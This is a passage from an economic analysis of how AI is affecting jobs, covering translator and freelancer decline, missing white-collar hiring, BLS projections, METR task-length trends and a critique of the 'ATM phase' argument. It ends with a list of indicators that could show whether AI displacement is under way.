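Translation is a better guide to later effects because software has been good at it for longer. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly over about five years, although in June 2024 a reassuring story from Michigan Public (2024) said that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". Translators' share of employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay is below that of the whole workforce. If total employment has grown by about 8 percent since that peak, as it did between 2021 and 2025, the number of translators has fallen by about 14 percent.

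The decline in translator employment may have started with Google Translate rather than chatbots. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. A second method, designed to isolate cause and effect, produced a result in the same direction. According to the Financial Times, Google Translate slowed the occupation's growth, and newer AI is shrinking it.

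Jobs and pay for translators have both weakened. Displacement explains this better than scarce human expertise, which should have raised the pay of the translators who remained. The amount of translation may well have grown, but machines can meet that demand.

Freelancers felt the effect sooner. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online platforms for easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. A freelancer often sells a single task, so a client can switch to AI without reorganising anyone's job.

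### The economy as a whole

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment is still far below that range, but the five years don't end until May 2030.

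Unemployment figures also leave out graduates who can't get the job they trained for and work in a café or stay at university instead. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

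By this estimate, the missing jobs equal about 0.9 percent of American employment and result from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This fits the prediction that AI will shift work toward physical and in-person jobs. But the pre-pandemic trend can't show what would have happened without AI, because interest rates and the demand for office work also changed.

Some executives, including those at the payments companies Block and Bolt, blame AI for layoffs. But the economist Tania Babina says in Pizzolato (2026), *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, that there is no systematic evidence of AI taking jobs. The executives' statements deserve little weight because executives have an obvious reason to blame AI rather than poor sales.

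The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, down from 10.9 percent in the previous decade. It projects a loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs, or 4.0 percent, and growth of 7.3 percent in computer and mathematical occupations. The Bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't be used to judge whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

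### Why jobs can lag behind what AI can do

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long each task takes skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report lengths of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

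The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

Even recent employment data therefore lag behind what AI can do. The Danish records end before AI could reliably complete half of all hour-long tasks. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI could manage at that success rate grew about 2.6-fold between June 2026, when the payroll data end, and November.

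METR's tasks are mostly in software, and AI is weaker at work where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff were shown tests designed by AI and found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many office jobs include work where success is hard to check.

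A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for most employers. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes ten steps and AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time. All ten are right in only 60 percent of months, so an accountant has to check everything. If AI improves to 99.5 percent per step, all ten are right in 95 percent of months, and occasional checks may be enough. An improvement of 4.5 percentage points per step could therefore remove most of the accountant's work.

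Firms also have to reorganise before they can benefit from AI, and many will shrink by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of workers left each year, a complete hiring freeze would take almost seven years to halve the number of people in an occupation.

### Is AI still in its "ATM phase"?

Schickling argues that today's AI resembles the ATM, which took over some tasks but left the structure of the work intact. In his view, larger job losses would come only when firms redesigned the work, as they did with mobile banking. He points out that employment in highly exposed occupations has generally kept pace and that layoffs are rare.

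He is roughly right about total employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of household data that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. He also writes that the hiring slowdown is broad rather than concentrated in AI-intensive fields, but the ADP data show that hiring of young workers slowed more in exposed occupations.

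His comparison doesn't support his conclusion that fears of widespread job loss are "likely overblown". In his own account, the ATM phase lasted about thirty years and ended in a steep fall in teller jobs. Someone who looked at the number of tellers in 1995 or 2005 would have seen no sign of that fall. A few years of stable employment after ChatGPT are about as likely if AI will eventually replace most office workers as if it won't, so they are weak evidence either way.

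The ATM phase also depended on banks opening new branches, which offset most of the labour that ATMs saved in each branch. Nobody has yet shown a comparable rise in demand for the services that AI makes cheaper. The calm period could also be much shorter for AI than it was for ATMs, because AI can help design the new way of working as well as do the tasks within it.

Better evidence could come from several places:

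- Prices and sales. If legal or accounting services get cheaper and people buy so much more that total human hours hold up, the teller story's mechanism is working. If sales rise while hours fall, AI is meeting the extra demand.
- Experienced workers. Rising dismissals, or less hiring of people in their thirties and forties, would suggest that AI is taking over more than beginners' work. A gap among those aged 26 to 30 is less telling, because people whom firms didn't hire at 23 will soon be in that group.
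- New firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner and employ more senior staff. If such firms take a large share of the market, employment could fall quickly even though established firms dismiss hardly anyone until they lose their customers.
- The life of new tasks. Repeating the Danish survey would show whether people still check and integrate AI's work a few years from now, or whether AI has taken that over too.
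- Pay for physical work. If it rises as office workers move into it, cheap cognitive work is making the remaining human work more valuable. If it falls, too many people are competing for that work, or robots have begun to do it.
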